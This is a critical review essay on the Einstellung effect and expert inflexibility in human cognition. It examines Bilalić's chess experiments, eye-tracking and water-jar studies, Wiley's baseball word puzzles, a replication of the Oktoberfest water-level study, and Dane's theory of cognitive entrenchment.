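The previous positions all involved short forcing sequences, but most decisions in a chess game concern longer-term plans. For a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues worked with an International Master to build three positions from one line of opening play. They recruited 12 specialists in that line: five Grandmasters, four Masters and three Candidate Masters. They chose specialists to reduce the difference in familiarity between the strongest players and the rest.

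In the first position, Black's best plan is a well-known pawn advance on the kingside. In the second, White's bishop stands one square further back, and the advance fails because White can keep the pawn that Black offers. The specialists knew both positions and solved them. The last position keeps the bishop on its new square but moves a white knight to where it can no longer help, so the advance is good again. The players had ten minutes to solve it.

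Four of the five Grandmasters found the plan, and none of the other seven players did. Most players mentioned the pawn advance but dismissed it because of the bishop's position. That position was usually a reliable sign that the advance was bad, but the reason for it no longer applied. The strongest players were also unimpressed by the advance at first, but they were dissatisfied with the other plans too, so they re-examined the advance more closely.

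This is quite different from Luchins's puzzles, where a familiar method kept people from seeing another. It is more like a professional dismissing an approach that failed in an earlier case without checking whether the cause of the failure is still there. This experiment is also the weakest of the three, with only 12 players and one critical position. Every player rejected the plan in the previous position before seeing the critical one. The critical position may simply have been too hard for anyone below Grandmaster level. An extinction problem would have helped settle this, as it did in the other experiments.

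### What other experts expected

Bilalić and colleagues also showed the critical problems, with both solutions, to 12 other experts with an average rating of 2231. They asked these experts to guess what percentage of players at each level would find the better solution.

| Group | Smothered mate: guess | Smothered mate: result | Ordinary positions: guess | Ordinary positions: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
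| International Masters | 86% | 50% | 97% (with Grandmasters) | 92% |
| Masters | 74% | 18% | 89% | 69% |
| Candidate Masters | 59% | 0% | 73% | 35% |

One of the 12 said that "No Master would miss" the shorter mate, but nine of the 11 Masters had missed it. The guesses were too high for every group, and the errors were larger for the weaker experts.

The paper interprets this as a sign that experts underestimate the Einstellung effect, and it probably is. But the 12 had already seen the answers, which tends to make a puzzle look easy. They might have been just as optimistic about a hard problem with no familiar solution in it. Asking them to guess the extinction scores as well would have separated the two explanations. Either way, strong players who knew their peers well could not tell from looking at a problem how many of those peers would fail.

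### Why the strongest players do better

Bilalić and colleagues favour the explanation that players build up a large stock of piece patterns in long-term memory through years of play, and that each pattern leads them to moves that suit it. Saariluoma (2001), in *Chess and content-oriented psychology of thinking*, calls a familiar pattern together with its moves a "thought model", gives the smothered mate as an example, and notes that better players have more of these models.

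A solution that a player has met often, in many different positions, is linked to many patterns in memory, so it comes to mind quickly. A rarer solution has fewer links and takes longer to retrieve. On this account, a player first recalls a solution and then briefly checks for a better one. An ordinary expert has too few links to the rarer solution to recall it in the few seconds that check lasts, but a Grandmaster has enough.

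This would explain why the best players succeeded without searching for longer. It also fits the ordinary positions, where strong players often saw the rarer and better move first. That result is hard to explain if the most practised response always comes to mind first, because even a grandmaster has presumably met the familiar solution more often. Bilalić and colleagues think the best players respond to small details of a position, which can bring a rare solution to mind before a common one. Other evidence suggests that recognition matters more than calculation at this level. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* found that a top grandmaster's strength fell only slightly when he played about six other grandmasters at once, with little time to look ahead.

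There are signs that knowledge can help people escape a misleading first idea outside chess too. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *When the solution is on the doorstep*, gave chess experts the mutilated checkerboard problem, which asks whether dominoes can cover a board that has lost two opposite corner squares. They cannot, because each domino covers one light and one dark square and the missing corners are the same colour. The chess experts solved it better than non-experts, presumably because the colours of the squares already meant something to them. Bilalić and colleagues also cite a study of bush-fire fighters in which experts made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context of the question. One senior expert gave the right answer where the others were confused, which is the same pattern as in chess, though it is only one person.

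The account has a gap because nobody measured how well each player had indexed each solution. The researchers infer strong indexing from a player finding the move, then use it to explain why the player found the move. A direct test would measure how quickly players recognise the rarer pattern by itself, then check whether their speed predicts who finds it beside a familiar one.

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that "the way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more." Their data don't quite support this as advice, because the experiments compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they improved. Players who were already flexible may be the ones who become Grandmasters, in which case further training would do less for a Candidate Master's flexibility than the comparison suggests.

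The better moves that the players missed were all ones that good players would recognise as sound chess, under rules that never change. More experience exposes a player to more of these rarer patterns, so it makes sense that it helps. Experience would not help in the same way with a solution that nobody in the field had yet seen. The researchers themselves remark that chess may not be the best place to look for inflexible experts, because players meet new positions in almost every game and so get constant practice in adapting.

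## Why do experts keep missing the better solution while they look for it?

The Candidate Masters who missed the three-move mate had all looked for something shorter than the smothered mate. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recorded where players looked to find out what that search involved (*Why good thoughts block better ones*, 2008). Their separate paper from the same year, *Inflexibility of Experts*, is about how success varies with skill.

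### Where the players looked

The researchers recruited new Candidate Masters and used the same two positions. One group started with the critical problem, and another tried only the extinction problem. Five players were given the critical problem, according to *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), a Scientific American article that reuses an earlier paper's title.

Chess players name a square by its column (a to h) and its row (1 to 8). Bilalić and colleagues counted three squares as crucial only to the smothered mate: g5, where the white knight starts, f7, where it gives mate, and g8, where White sacrifices the queen. They counted four squares as crucial only to the shorter mate: h6, where the queen moves without giving check, h7 and g7, where it can then give mate, and b2, from which White attacks g7 along a diagonal. Players took different amounts of time,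 so the researchers analysed the first ten seconds and the last five separately and split the rest into four equal parts.

None of the players on the critical problem found the short mate. They said they were looking for one, but they kept their eyes mainly on the smothered-mate squares and spent little time on the other four. All the players on the extinction problem found the short mate. They divided their gaze evenly at first, then moved it to the short-mate squares shortly before announcing the answer.

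The players given the critical problem were shocked to hear they had missed a quicker win. One insisted that the researchers must have shown him a different position, because "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

In the earlier experiment, players who failed gave up about eight seconds after spotting the smothered mate, so they might have stopped too soon. The eye movements suggest their search was also narrow. A player who spends those seconds on f7 and g8 is unlikely to find a mate on h7 by searching the same way for a few more seconds, although two minutes might still have been enough.

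The measure may exaggerate how narrow the search was. The knight on g5 also supports the queen's mate on h7, so a player looking at g5 could have been thinking about either mate. Bilalić and McLeod's claim in the magazine that people in this state are "literally blind" to some details is too strong, because the players did look briefly at the short-mate squares.

The smothered mate seemed to slow players down even in the extinction problem, where it was no longer possible. Players who had failed the critical problem took 78 seconds to solve the extinction problem, while players of similar strength who had not seen the critical problem took 37. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that the smothered mate was still distracting the slower group, who might have been expected to be faster because they already knew almost the whole position. If they are right, an extinction problem underestimates the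 effect because the people it tests are still partly affected.

That conclusion rests on a comparison of small groups whose solving times vary a lot. The Candidate Masters in *Inflexibility of Experts* needed 120 seconds, while another group that did the same two problems in the same order needed 78. That difference is as large as the one between 78 and 37. The magazine article gives 37 seconds as the average time players spent on the critical problem before they settled for the smothered mate, which adds some confusion.

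### How the first idea steers the search

Bilalić and colleagues explain the eye movements by proposing that recognition activates a schema, which then directs attention. Here a queen and knight close to a king with little room bring the smothered mate to mind, and the player looks at the squares it needs. The knight can reach f7 and the queen can go to g8, so the player becomes surer of the smothered mate while seeing nothing that favours another solution.

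This can happen to a player who is neither careless nor stubborn. Everything they notice is accurate, but it all comes from the part of the board where their first idea was bound to look good. This is also why the search feels open-minded to them and they honestly describe it that way.

Bilalić and colleagues say that people may fail to notice information that does not fit the schema, or notice it and discard it. The eye recordings are evidence of not noticing. The opening specialists in the third chess experiment did something closer to discarding when they considered the right pawn advance and dismissed it because of where a bishop stood. Telling people to look more widely might help in the smothered-mate position, but it would not have helped the specialists, who had already considered the right move.

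Expertise speeds up recognition of the familiar solution, which is the first step in missing the better one. Sheridan and Reingold built four chess positions that each seemed to offer a familiar mating attack in one corner, and had players look at the centre of the board before each position appeared. The experts' eyes reached the corner after 0.41 seconds on average, compared with 0.72 seconds for unrated club players. Most players in both groups later said they had considered the familiar move first.

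People looking for an alternative often seem to start from the familiar solution and vary it. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes think-aloud records from the water-jar task in which people kept starting with the wrong element even while searching for another method. The chess players may have done something similar. Both mates begin with the same queen check, and a player who hopes to shorten the smothered mate has good reason to keep looking at f7 and g8.

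### Does looking in the wrong place cause the failure?

The players may have looked at f7 because they were already thinking about the smothered mate. If so, their gaze was a result of the block, and moving it elsewhere would not help. *Linking attentional processes and conceptual problem solving* distinguishes the effect of thinking on where people look from the effect of looking on how they think, and notes that relatively few studies have investigated either. Eye-movement recordings alone cannot separate the two. An experimenter would have to steer players' eyes towards h6 and h7, perhaps by making those squares flash, and see whether more of them found the short mate.

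The timing of eye movements provides some indirect evidence. In one of Sheridan and Reingold's positions, the nine experts who found the best move looked at the misleading corner less and less over time. The eight experts and eight novices who chose the familiar move showed no such decline. But Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022) pointed out in *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* that the successful players might have looked away because they had already found the best move.

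Ninomiya and colleagues returned to the water jars to avoid this problem, because people's answers to each puzzle show which method they are still using. Sixty students saw five jars in a row, labelled A to E. They were given eight practice puzzles that required C − D − E, then fifty critical puzzles that they could also solve with C − A. In one example, the jars held 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 units and the target was 14, which is both 79 − 24 − 41 and 79 − 65. Only the short method uses a jar on the left, so the time a student spent looking there shows how much attention they gave to information that the practised method does not need.

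The main comparison was between 21 students who started with the practised method and later switched, and 15 who never switched.

| Share of looking time on the left-hand jars | Fourth of the eight practice puzzles | Two puzzles before the switch | One puzzle before | Puzzle of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who switched | 14.0% | 11.1% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| Students who never switched | 16.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

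Midway through the practice puzzles, students who later switched methods and those who never did looked at the left-hand jars about equally. The students who later switched kept looking at them almost as much while they were still using the practised method, whereas the others nearly stopped. The later figures for students who never switched are estimates for around the eighteenth puzzle, when the others switched on average.

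This is better evidence than the chess studies offer that a wider spread of attention comes before the discovery. But the differences before the switch were only modestly significant (p of about 0.03), and a student might have begun to suspect a shorter method before reporting it. Ninomiya and colleagues interviewed the students and excluded four who admitted reporting the short method late, though others could easily have failed to mention a vague suspicion. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* describes an earlier experiment in which people paid less attention to a useless letter several seconds before they solved the anagram, even when the answer seemed to come to them suddenly. The extra looks at the left-hand jars could similarly be the start of a discovery that the student was not yet aware of.

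Ninomiya and colleagues also had to exclude students who found the short method on the first or second critical puzzle, because there were too few earlier trials to analyse. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the people least affected by practice.

Familiarity can also slow people down without holding their gaze. In the main experiment of *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, 60 students had to make a five-letter word from three central letters and two of the three letters around them. Correct answers took 15.3 seconds when the central letters spelled a word and 13.4 seconds when they did not. The small difference in accuracy was not significant. When the central letters formed a word, students spent less time on them at each visit and more time on the letters around them. The article suggests that a word is easy to remember but hard to combine with other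 letters. The experiment does not contradict the chess result, because a familiar word is not the same as a familiar solution, but it is a reason to doubt that one pattern of attention explains every case researchers call an Einstellung effect.

### When the familiar answer is good enough

About half of Sheridan and Reingold's players in each group chose the familiar move when it was good but not best. No expert chose it when it was a blunder. The good move was a bishop check that gave White an advantage, and the better one was a quiet knight move on the other side of the board. In the blunder positions, players in both groups gradually looked away from the corner where the familiar move was.

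Sheridan and Reingold attribute the difference to feedback, since only a blunder shows the player that the idea fails. A decent move gives the player no reason to look further, and neither does a smothered mate, which wins the game. The effect should therefore be strongest when the familiar answer shows no sign of failure.

The explanation fits the water jars, where people were more likely to keep the long method when it still worked, but Sheridan and Reingold's evidence for it is weak. Only one of their four positions had a familiar move that was good but not best, and it differed from the others in many ways. Every player also saw the positions in the same order, with the three where the familiar move was a blunder last, so the players might have learned to distrust attacks in the corner. Eight filler positions that hid the purpose of the experiment make this less likely but don't rule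 it out. A better test would use two versions of one position, with a small change that turns the familiar move from a decent one into a blunder, and give each version to half of the players.

The interviews after the experiment also complicate the explanation. Two of the eight experts and four of the eight novices who chose the bishop check had not ruled out that it led to checkmate, so they thought they might have a winning move and weren't settling for a decent one. Most of the others thought the check improved White's position, though some of the experts among them were unsure whether it was the best move. A familiar answer can therefore seem good enough because it is adequate or because the person has not checked it properly, and checking it more carefully would reveal a mistake only in the second case.

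Seeing that a method fails helps people, but it doesn't always lead them to a better one. Sheridan and Reingold reported that all the experts avoided the blunders. Bilalić and McLeod later described this as detecting the alternative, but a player can reject a bad move without finding the best one. In Luchins's experiment, most of the volunteers who had practised a formula failed the extinction problem, even though the formula plainly gave the wrong number. Bilalić and colleagues cite research on insight problems in which people kept trying a method that had repeatedly failed.

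People can also find a better method while their usual one still works. In the experiment by Ninomiya and colleagues, the practised method never failed, yet 31 of the 46 students who had used it on at least one critical puzzle eventually found the short method. They had fifty chances, whereas a chess player has one chance at a position. Having a good-enough answer may therefore make people likely to miss a better one on any single attempt, but they may still find it eventually.

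### Does the same mechanism explain other biases?

In their 2010 paper, Bilalić and colleagues proposed that many other biases also arise because the first idea controls attention. Their examples include confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes), doctors who miss symptoms that don't fit their first diagnosis, and political experts who keep their theories after their predictions fail. They also mention that people asked to list the American states recall fewer of them if they are first given a few as examples.

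They offered this as a hypothesis and hoped that future work would test it. Four years later, Bilalić and McLeod wrote in the magazine that the Einstellung effect "is the basis for many cognitive biases". They supported this with further examples, such as jurors who form an early opinion and interviewers swayed by a candidate's looks, but these only resemble the chess result and could have different causes.

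The closest match comes from radiology. Radiologists who find one abnormality on a chest X-ray often miss another, but see the second at once when it appears alone. The X-ray with both abnormalities is like a critical problem, the one with only the second is like an extinction problem, and in both fields people are searching a picture. But Sheridan and Reingold note that the cause of these misses is controversial, and they suggest biased attention only as one possibility.

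Scientists' attachment to their theories is harder to explain this way. Bilalić and McLeod use the example of the French neurologist Paul Broca, whose reasoning the biologist Stephen Jay Gould examined in *The Mismeasure of Man*. Broca used body size to explain why French brains were smaller on average than German ones, but he did not make the same correction when women's brains turned out to be smaller than men's. He obviously knew about body size, so his error was not a failure to notice it. The uncorrected result also supported his view of women, whereas the chess players had no stake in the smothered mate and would have been pleased to find a shorter solution.

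Broca plausibly had no reason to look for a correction to the result for women because he expected that result, just as a player who sees the smothered mate has no reason to look further. That would make the good-enough condition more relevant to Broca than eye movements are. But it does not show whether he failed to think of the correction or preferred not to apply it. The same doubt applies to the finding that people accept weaker evidence for their own views than for opposing ones, because they have the opposing evidence in front of them and the bias appears in how they judge it.

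Researchers also disagree about whether confirmation bias explains the Einstellung effect or the reverse. Ninomiya and colleagues list confirmation bias as one of the explanations that others have given, along with the idea that recalling a method activates related knowledge in memory. Bilalić and colleagues propose that the mechanism behind the Einstellung effect produces confirmation bias. Neither explains the other if both are names for the same tendency to favour a first idea.

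The chess experiments were convincing because the researchers could remove the familiar solution and show that the player could find the better one. Experimenters cannot remove a theory that a scientist has held for twenty years. The nearest substitute is to compare scientists who hold the theory with equally able ones who do not, but the two groups will usually also differ in training and experience.

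## Do experts do worse than novices when the task itself changes?

When a chess master overlooks a better move, the rules are still the ones the master studied. Other researchers have changed the task itself and tested people who were good at the old version. Accounts of these studies often confuse experts losing part of their lead over novices with experts falling behind them.

Suppose experienced typists manage 80 words a minute and beginners 20, and someone then swaps a few keys on their keyboards. If the typists drop to 50 and the beginners to 18, the typists have lost far more speed, but an employer would still hire them. If the typists drop to 15, their experience has become a handicap, and only then would the employer have a reason to prefer beginners.

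### Bridge with new rules

In bridge, two pairs of players bid on how many rounds, called tricks, they expect to win, and then play the hand. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play a modified version against a computer. Perceptual changes altered only how the game looked, as renaming the suits would, while structural changes altered how it worked, as a new rule about who leads the next trick would. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) describes the modified version as having a different bidding procedure.

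According to Bilalić and colleagues, the structural changes gave the experts more trouble than the novices, while the perceptual changes troubled the novices more. The experts' lead shrank in the modified game, but they still outperformed the novices.

Experts probably lost more from the rule changes because they plan around how bids and tricks fit together, and a new rule can ruin such a plan. New suit names barely affect it, but they disrupt novices, who rely on what the cards look like. Another possible explanation is that beginners who play badly can't get much worse. In that case, novices should have lost less than experts from both kinds of change, but they lost more from the perceptual ones.

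Wiley reports that in 1991 Marchant and colleagues gave expert accountants and novices information about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. The experts were less likely than the novices to apply the law correctly. An experienced accountant has presumably claimed such deductions many times, whereas a novice has little to go on except the new rule. The experts did worse on a question about one rule, not on preparing a whole tax return.

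### Baseball and word puzzles

Jennifer Wiley tested whether knowledge of a subject can act as a mental set. She used puzzles in which people see three words and look for a fourth that forms a familiar phrase with each. For BLUE, KNIFE and COTTAGE, the answer is "cheese".

Some of her puzzles began with a word from baseball. The answer to PLATE, BROKEN and REST is "home", as in "home plate" (where the batter stands), "broken home" and "rest home". For PLATE, BROKEN and SHOT, "home" fits the first two words but not the third, and the answer is "glass". The words appeared one at a time, so a baseball fan had several seconds to settle on "home" before the third word ruled it out.

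In the first experiment in Wiley's *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (1997), 24 undergraduates solved the puzzles and then took a 45-question test of baseball knowledge. Wiley split them at a score of 15 into two groups of 12.

| Group | Neutral puzzles solved | Baseball answer correct | Baseball answer misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less baseball knowledge | 50% | 40% | 40% |
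| More baseball knowledge | 50% | 38% | 15% |

The more knowledgeable students did as well as the others on neutral puzzles, so they were not worse at word puzzles in general, but they did much worse on the misleading ones. They also gave wrong answers related to baseball on 31% of the misleading puzzles, compared with 11% for the others, though with so few students this difference could be chance.

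If baseball knowledge draws people towards "home", it should help them when "home" is right, but in the table the knowledgeable students did no better on those puzzles than the less knowledgeable ones. Each student saw only five such puzzles, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit. Even the less knowledgeable students recognised all the baseball terms, which would also have made a benefit harder to see.

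Wiley ran a second experiment with 40 people. Before the puzzles, half of them did what looked like a memory task, in which they formed phrases that suggested the wrong answers. Without this task, people who knew less about baseball solved 46% of the misleading puzzles, and people who knew more solved 27%. With it, those who knew less solved only 32%, and those who knew more solved 36%, which was not significantly different from 27%. For those who knew less, a few minutes of exposure therefore lowered their scores about as much as knowing a lot about baseball did for the others. Wiley concluded that the task gave the knowledgeable people nothing new, because their own knowledge had already brought the wrong answers to mind.

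Wiley's 1998 paper reports three experiments of this kind, with similar results. Wiley and Jolly (2003) recall in *When two heads are better than one expert* that novices typically solved about four of ten misleading puzzles and knowledgeable people about two. The 1997 and 1998 papers both come from Wiley's doctoral dissertation, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

Calling these participants experts is generous. The best score on the knowledge test in the first experiment was 32 out of 45, and 15 was enough to put a student in the knowledgeable group. Wiley also warned that she had not studied how experts solve creative problems inside their own field. The puzzles show that knowledge can make people worse than novices at a task, but the task here was finding a word that goes with other words, such as "shot".

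### Waitresses and tilted glasses

The best-known case of experience hurting performance comes from the water-level task, which the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget used with children. A person sees a drawing of a tilted glass and draws the surface of the water in it. The surface stays level when a glass tilts, but up to 40% of adults draw it more than 5 degrees off.

In *The Price of Expertise*, Hecht and Proffitt (1995) gave 120 people in Munich the water-level task, which asks people to draw the surface of the water in a tilted container. They tested 20 Oktoberfest waitresses, 20 bartenders, 20 housewives, 20 bus drivers, 20 male graduate students and 20 female graduate students. The waitresses and bartenders all had at least five years of experience. Hecht and Proffitt counted a line as correct if it was within 5 degrees of horizontal. Only 33% of the waitresses and bartenders drew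 a correct line, compared with 53% of the bus drivers and housewives.

Hecht and Proffitt attributed this to what the job trains people to watch. To avoid spilling, a waitress has to keep track of the beer in relation to the rim of the glass, and the ground hardly matters. People who judge a line against a tilted frame tend to see the true horizontal as tilted the same way. So someone used to judging liquid against its glass should draw the surface too far towards the tilt of the glass, and nearly all the wrong answers leaned that way.

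Hecht and Proffitt's evidence was weaker than their headline result suggests. Five waitresses and six housewives answered correctly, and the two groups' average errors did not differ significantly. Much of the effect came from the men, as 15 of the 20 bus drivers were correct but only 8 of the 20 bartenders. Waitresses with more years on the job made larger errors (r = 0.41), which Hecht and Proffitt took as evidence against the idea that people who are bad at the task happen to become waitresses. But a correlation of that size among 20 people is not significant on the usual two-sided test (p is about 0.07), and the most experienced waitresses were probably also the oldest. Hecht and Proffitt note that older people tend to do worse on the task.

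Two years later, *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited* (Vasta et al., 1997) found the opposite in North America. Bartenders, waiters and waitresses were more accurate than salespeople and clerical workers of the same gender, age and education. This study was better controlled but also had only 20 people in each group, so either result could have been due to chance.

Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, returned to the Oktoberfest to try to settle the question. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, consulted Hecht and Proffitt about the materials, and recruited 407 people. After they excluded people who had left the glass blank and comparison participants who had served drinks before, 370 remained.

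| Group | 1995: people | 1995: correct | 2026: people | 2026: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waitresses (in 2026, servers of any gender) | 20 | 25% | 146 | 65% |
| Bartenders | 20 | 40% | 54 | 43% |
| Bus drivers | 20 | 75% | 17 | 29% |
| Students | 40 | 73% | 153 | 54% |
| Housewives | 20 | 30% | none | none |

In 2026, 59% of the servers and bartenders were correct, compared with 51% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Average errors were almost identical, at 9.2 and 9.5 degrees. The 1995 difference in average error was 0.67 standard deviations, and the new study had a better than 99% chance of detecting one that large. The results did not change after adjusting for gender, age and education, or after leaving out servers and bartenders with less than five years of experience.

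The comparison group in 2026 was mostly students, because Tenney and colleagues could include only 17 bus drivers. Those 17 did worst, with 29% correct, whereas the bus drivers of 1995 had been among the best, with 75%. A swing that large shows how little we can learn about an occupation from a group of 20. Tenney and colleagues also watched servers at work and thought the servers cared more about putting heavy mugs down quickly than about avoiding spills, which casts doubt on the original explanation too.

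Tenney and colleagues added a second physics question, about the path of a canister dropped from a plane. The servers and bartenders did worse than the comparison group, 31% to 42%, though the gap was no longer significant after adjustment for gender, age and education. Perhaps they were weaker at such questions in general, and their work helped them match the comparison group on the water task. Tenney and colleagues, whose study is by far the largest of the three, preferred the simpler reading that the job makes no meaningful difference. The waitresses should no longer count as a case of experts doing worse than novices, although Bilalić, Dane and many others have cited them as one.

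### Fire commanders and radiologists

In a study that Bilalić and colleagues cite, Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner asked experienced bush-fire commanders to predict how a fire would spread. The commanders gave different predictions for physically identical fires, depending on whether the question described a fire that needed controlling or one lit on purpose to burn off fuel. They seem to have kept separate rules for the two situations and applied whichever set matched the description.

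This is a real failure, because fire spreads the same way whoever lit it. But the finding compares experts' answers across two contexts, so it can't show whether novices would have done better.

Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to search the scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. Twenty of them did not notice the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. The chess players, by comparison, had spent little time looking at the squares they needed.

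The radiologists did better than the non-experts who did the same search, although people often describe the study as an example of expert blindness. The radiologists found far more of the nodules, and a few of them saw the gorilla, while none of the non-experts did. What the radiologists missed is better explained by the instruction to look for nodules than by their training, since both groups had that instruction.

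In other research, novices did better than experts on questions about surface details. In the studies that Wiley reviews, doctors diagnosed more accurately than third-year interns but remembered less of the exact information they had used. Expert programmers were worse than novices at recognising programs they had analysed. Expert radiologists remembered unusual features of X-rays better but were noticeably worse at recognising normal ones. The experts had remembered what mattered for the job and forgotten the rest, which usually works well. These results fit the bridge study, where experts also seemed to rely less on how things looked.

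### Is a changed game a new game?

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet object to using studies like these as evidence that experts are inflexible. They argue that bridge with new rules is a new game in which nobody is yet an expert. Similarly, the waitresses were experts at serving drinks, not at the water-level task, and people who know baseball are experts in a baseball quiz, not in word puzzles. In their view, the studies show only that people have trouble moving from the field they know to a related one.

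The objection is valid for the word puzzles. A fan who answers "home" too often knows no less about baseball, and nobody needs baseball knowledge to solve the puzzles.

The argument that a changed task falls outside experts' field works less well for bridge. The same paper defines flexibility of thought as the ability to adapt to problems that need new or modified methods, and a bridge player facing a new rule has that kind of problem. If every change that troubles experts puts them outside their field, then experts are flexible by definition and no experiment could show otherwise.

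It is also hard to say how much a game must change before it counts as a new one. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) tested chess players who specialised in different openings. On positions from their own opening, they solved problems and recalled positions about as well as players one standard deviation (about 200 rating points) stronger. They lost that advantage on positions from other openings, though the rules were the same. The change in bridge was larger, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

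The accountants are the hardest case for the objection, because tax law changes regularly and applying the new law is part of an accountant's job. An accountant who has just read that a deduction no longer counts and claims it anyway has made a mistake in accounting. Bilalić and colleagues do not discuss this study.

If we accept the objection and describe the results as negative transfer, the label fits the accountants and the baseball fans, who did worse than people without the old knowledge. It fits the bridge experts only in part. Some of what they knew about cards got in the way and reduced their lead over the novices, but most of it still helped, so their overall transfer was positive.

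Old knowledge can get in the way when the problems experts trained on change, even if we call the changed task a different game. Bridge players whose federation adopted a new rule would still have to play under it. The objection is correct, though, that these studies provide little evidence about whether experts are rigid on the problems they trained for.

The label "negative transfer" could mislead, because people usually notice negative transfer quickly, and in some of these cases they don't. Bridge players find out quickly that a plan has failed because they lose the trick. An accountant who claims a deduction that no longer exists may not find out until the tax office writes. In Hecht and Proffitt's study, some of the waitresses and bartenders who had drawn the water wrongly would not believe the right answer until the experimenter demonstrated it. How long an old habit survives a change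 probably depends more on how soon the person finds out that it no longer works than on whether we call the task new.

### Losing a lead and falling behind

Experts did worse than novices on questions where one piece of old knowledge suggested a wrong answer and little else they knew could help. The accountants had to decide whether a particular deduction still applied, and the baseball fans had to set aside the word "home". Wiley designed her misleading puzzles to have this effect. In bridge, by contrast, remembering which cards have been played and working out who holds the rest are as useful under the new rules as under the old, so a player can misapply one habit and still win.

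Most professional work is more like the hand of bridge. An expert may therefore do worse than a novice on one step of a job but better overall, and a study that tests only that step will underrate the expert. It is also possible to overrate the expert, because if a job depends on the step that has changed, as a tax return might depend on a single large deduction, the expert's other skills may not make up for getting it wrong.

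The contrast between surface and structural change is plausible but rests mainly on the bridge study. It may not be strict, because changing only the description altered the fire commanders' predictions. Experts may ignore how a problem looks in most cases but still rely on one feature of its appearance to choose a method. If that feature no longer goes with the method, even a superficial change could mislead them.

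Wiley's participants had 30 seconds to answer after the third word appeared, and Marchant's accountants had only just read about the new law. Both studies therefore measured how experts respond when they first meet a change. We can't tell from them whether the same accountants would still have claimed the deduction a year later.

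## What is cognitive entrenchment, and when does Dane expect it?

Dane's theory of cognitive entrenchment explains how an expert's inflexibility could last beyond the first encounter with a new rule. He argued that the inflexibility comes from schemas that experts build up over years, which would not change quickly. He also argued that experts can stay flexible, although popular accounts of his 2010 article often omit this.

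### Why experts' schemas become stable

In Dane's account, as summarised in Trinh's *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (2019), people's schemas grow larger, more detailed and more accurate as they go from novice to expert, with more links between ideas. These changes help experts make decisions faster, remember facts in their field better and recognise patterns more easily, according to *Cognitive entrenchment, a term that describes the rigidity that may encrust expertise*, Law Department Management Blog's summary of Dane's article for company lawyers.

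*A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment* quotes Dane as writing that the stability of experts' schemas "may emerge, at least in part, from the frequency" with which the experts use them. A surgeon who does the same operation three times a week follows the same steps and watches for the same warning signs each time, and each success confirms them.

The links between ideas may also make schemas hard to change. When the law redefines a term, a new tax lawyer has one fact to replace, but a lawyer with twenty years' experience may also have to rework what they know about fifty other rules that depend on the old definition. The blog post attributes experts' resistance to change to this richer network of knowledge.

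If frequent use is the main cause of entrenchment, a year away from the job should loosen an expert's schemas. If the links are the main cause, a break would do little, because the expert would still have to work through everything that a change affects. The water-jar experiments offer some support for frequent use, since Crooks and McNeil's students found the long method harder to give up the more they had practised it. But they had learned a single formula, which has few links to anything else.

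### Three costs of stable schemas

Dane linked stable schemas to limits on solving problems, adapting and generating new ideas. When solving problems, experts already have what they consider the best method, so they are unlikely to look for another. The blog post gives the Einstellung effect as an example.

Adapting is harder because a new rule can disrupt the expectations built into a schema. Dane drew on studies of bridge players and accountants done long before he proposed his theory.

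Stable schemas could limit new ideas because people mostly build ideas out of what they already know. Experts whose knowledge is tightly organised will tend to combine things in ways their field already accepts. This drawback is the hardest to demonstrate. *If Experts Converge on the Same Answer are they Less Creative* (2011) describes Scrabble positions in which beginners suggest many different words while the experts all choose the same seven-letter one. The experts may agree because they have all found the best word, even though the beginners' answers look more original. We can attribute the experts' agreement to rigid knowledge only if they missed a better answer.

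### Task environment and attention

Dane argues that entrenchment depends on a person's task environment and focus of attention as well as their expertise, so the most skilled people in a field need not be the least flexible. Trinh describes these two factors as possible solutions for experts.

The first is to work in a dynamic environment within the field. Suppose two accountants have been practising for twenty years. One prepares the same kind of return every spring under rules that rarely change, while the other advises clients on new tax laws as they come into force. The second accountant has to revise her schemas regularly because parts of what she knew no longer apply. She uses them as often as the first accountant uses his, but they have less chance to become fixed.

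The second is to spend more attention on tasks outside the field. An engineer who teaches in the evenings or volunteers as a treasurer spends less time using engineering schemas and also learns other ways of organising a problem. The first of these effects follows from Dane's point about frequent use. The second effect requires people to carry a way of thinking from one field to another, which they often fail to do.

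Both of Dane's solutions change experts' work without requiring them to know less about their field. Trinh mentions a proposal that organisations could use people with intermediate knowledge instead of experts, but objects that organisations would then lose the advantages experts bring.

A year later, Dane applied the idea to his own profession in *Changing the tune of academic writing*, arguing that institutional pressures entrench academics in a stilted style. He recommended writing for readers outside universities, writing creatively and reading widely. All three take academics' attention outside their usual work, but the article is an appeal to colleagues and doesn't test whether this helps.

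Dane's claim about environments could explain why stronger chess players missed fewer of the better moves, since constantly facing new positions should keep their schemas flexible. But the rules of chess never change, so someone could equally call chess a stable environment and expect its masters to be rigid. If researchers choose the label after seeing the results, the theory can explain any result. To test the theory, they would have to say in advance how to tell a dynamic environment from a stable one.

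### A theory article with no new data

Dane's 2010 article develops a theory from existing research and reports no new experiment or survey. Law Department Management Blog's *The more lawyers become experts, possibly, the less cognitively flexible they become* correctly calls the article "theory-based" but describes the trade-off between expertise and flexibility without mentioning that Dane thought experts could avoid it.

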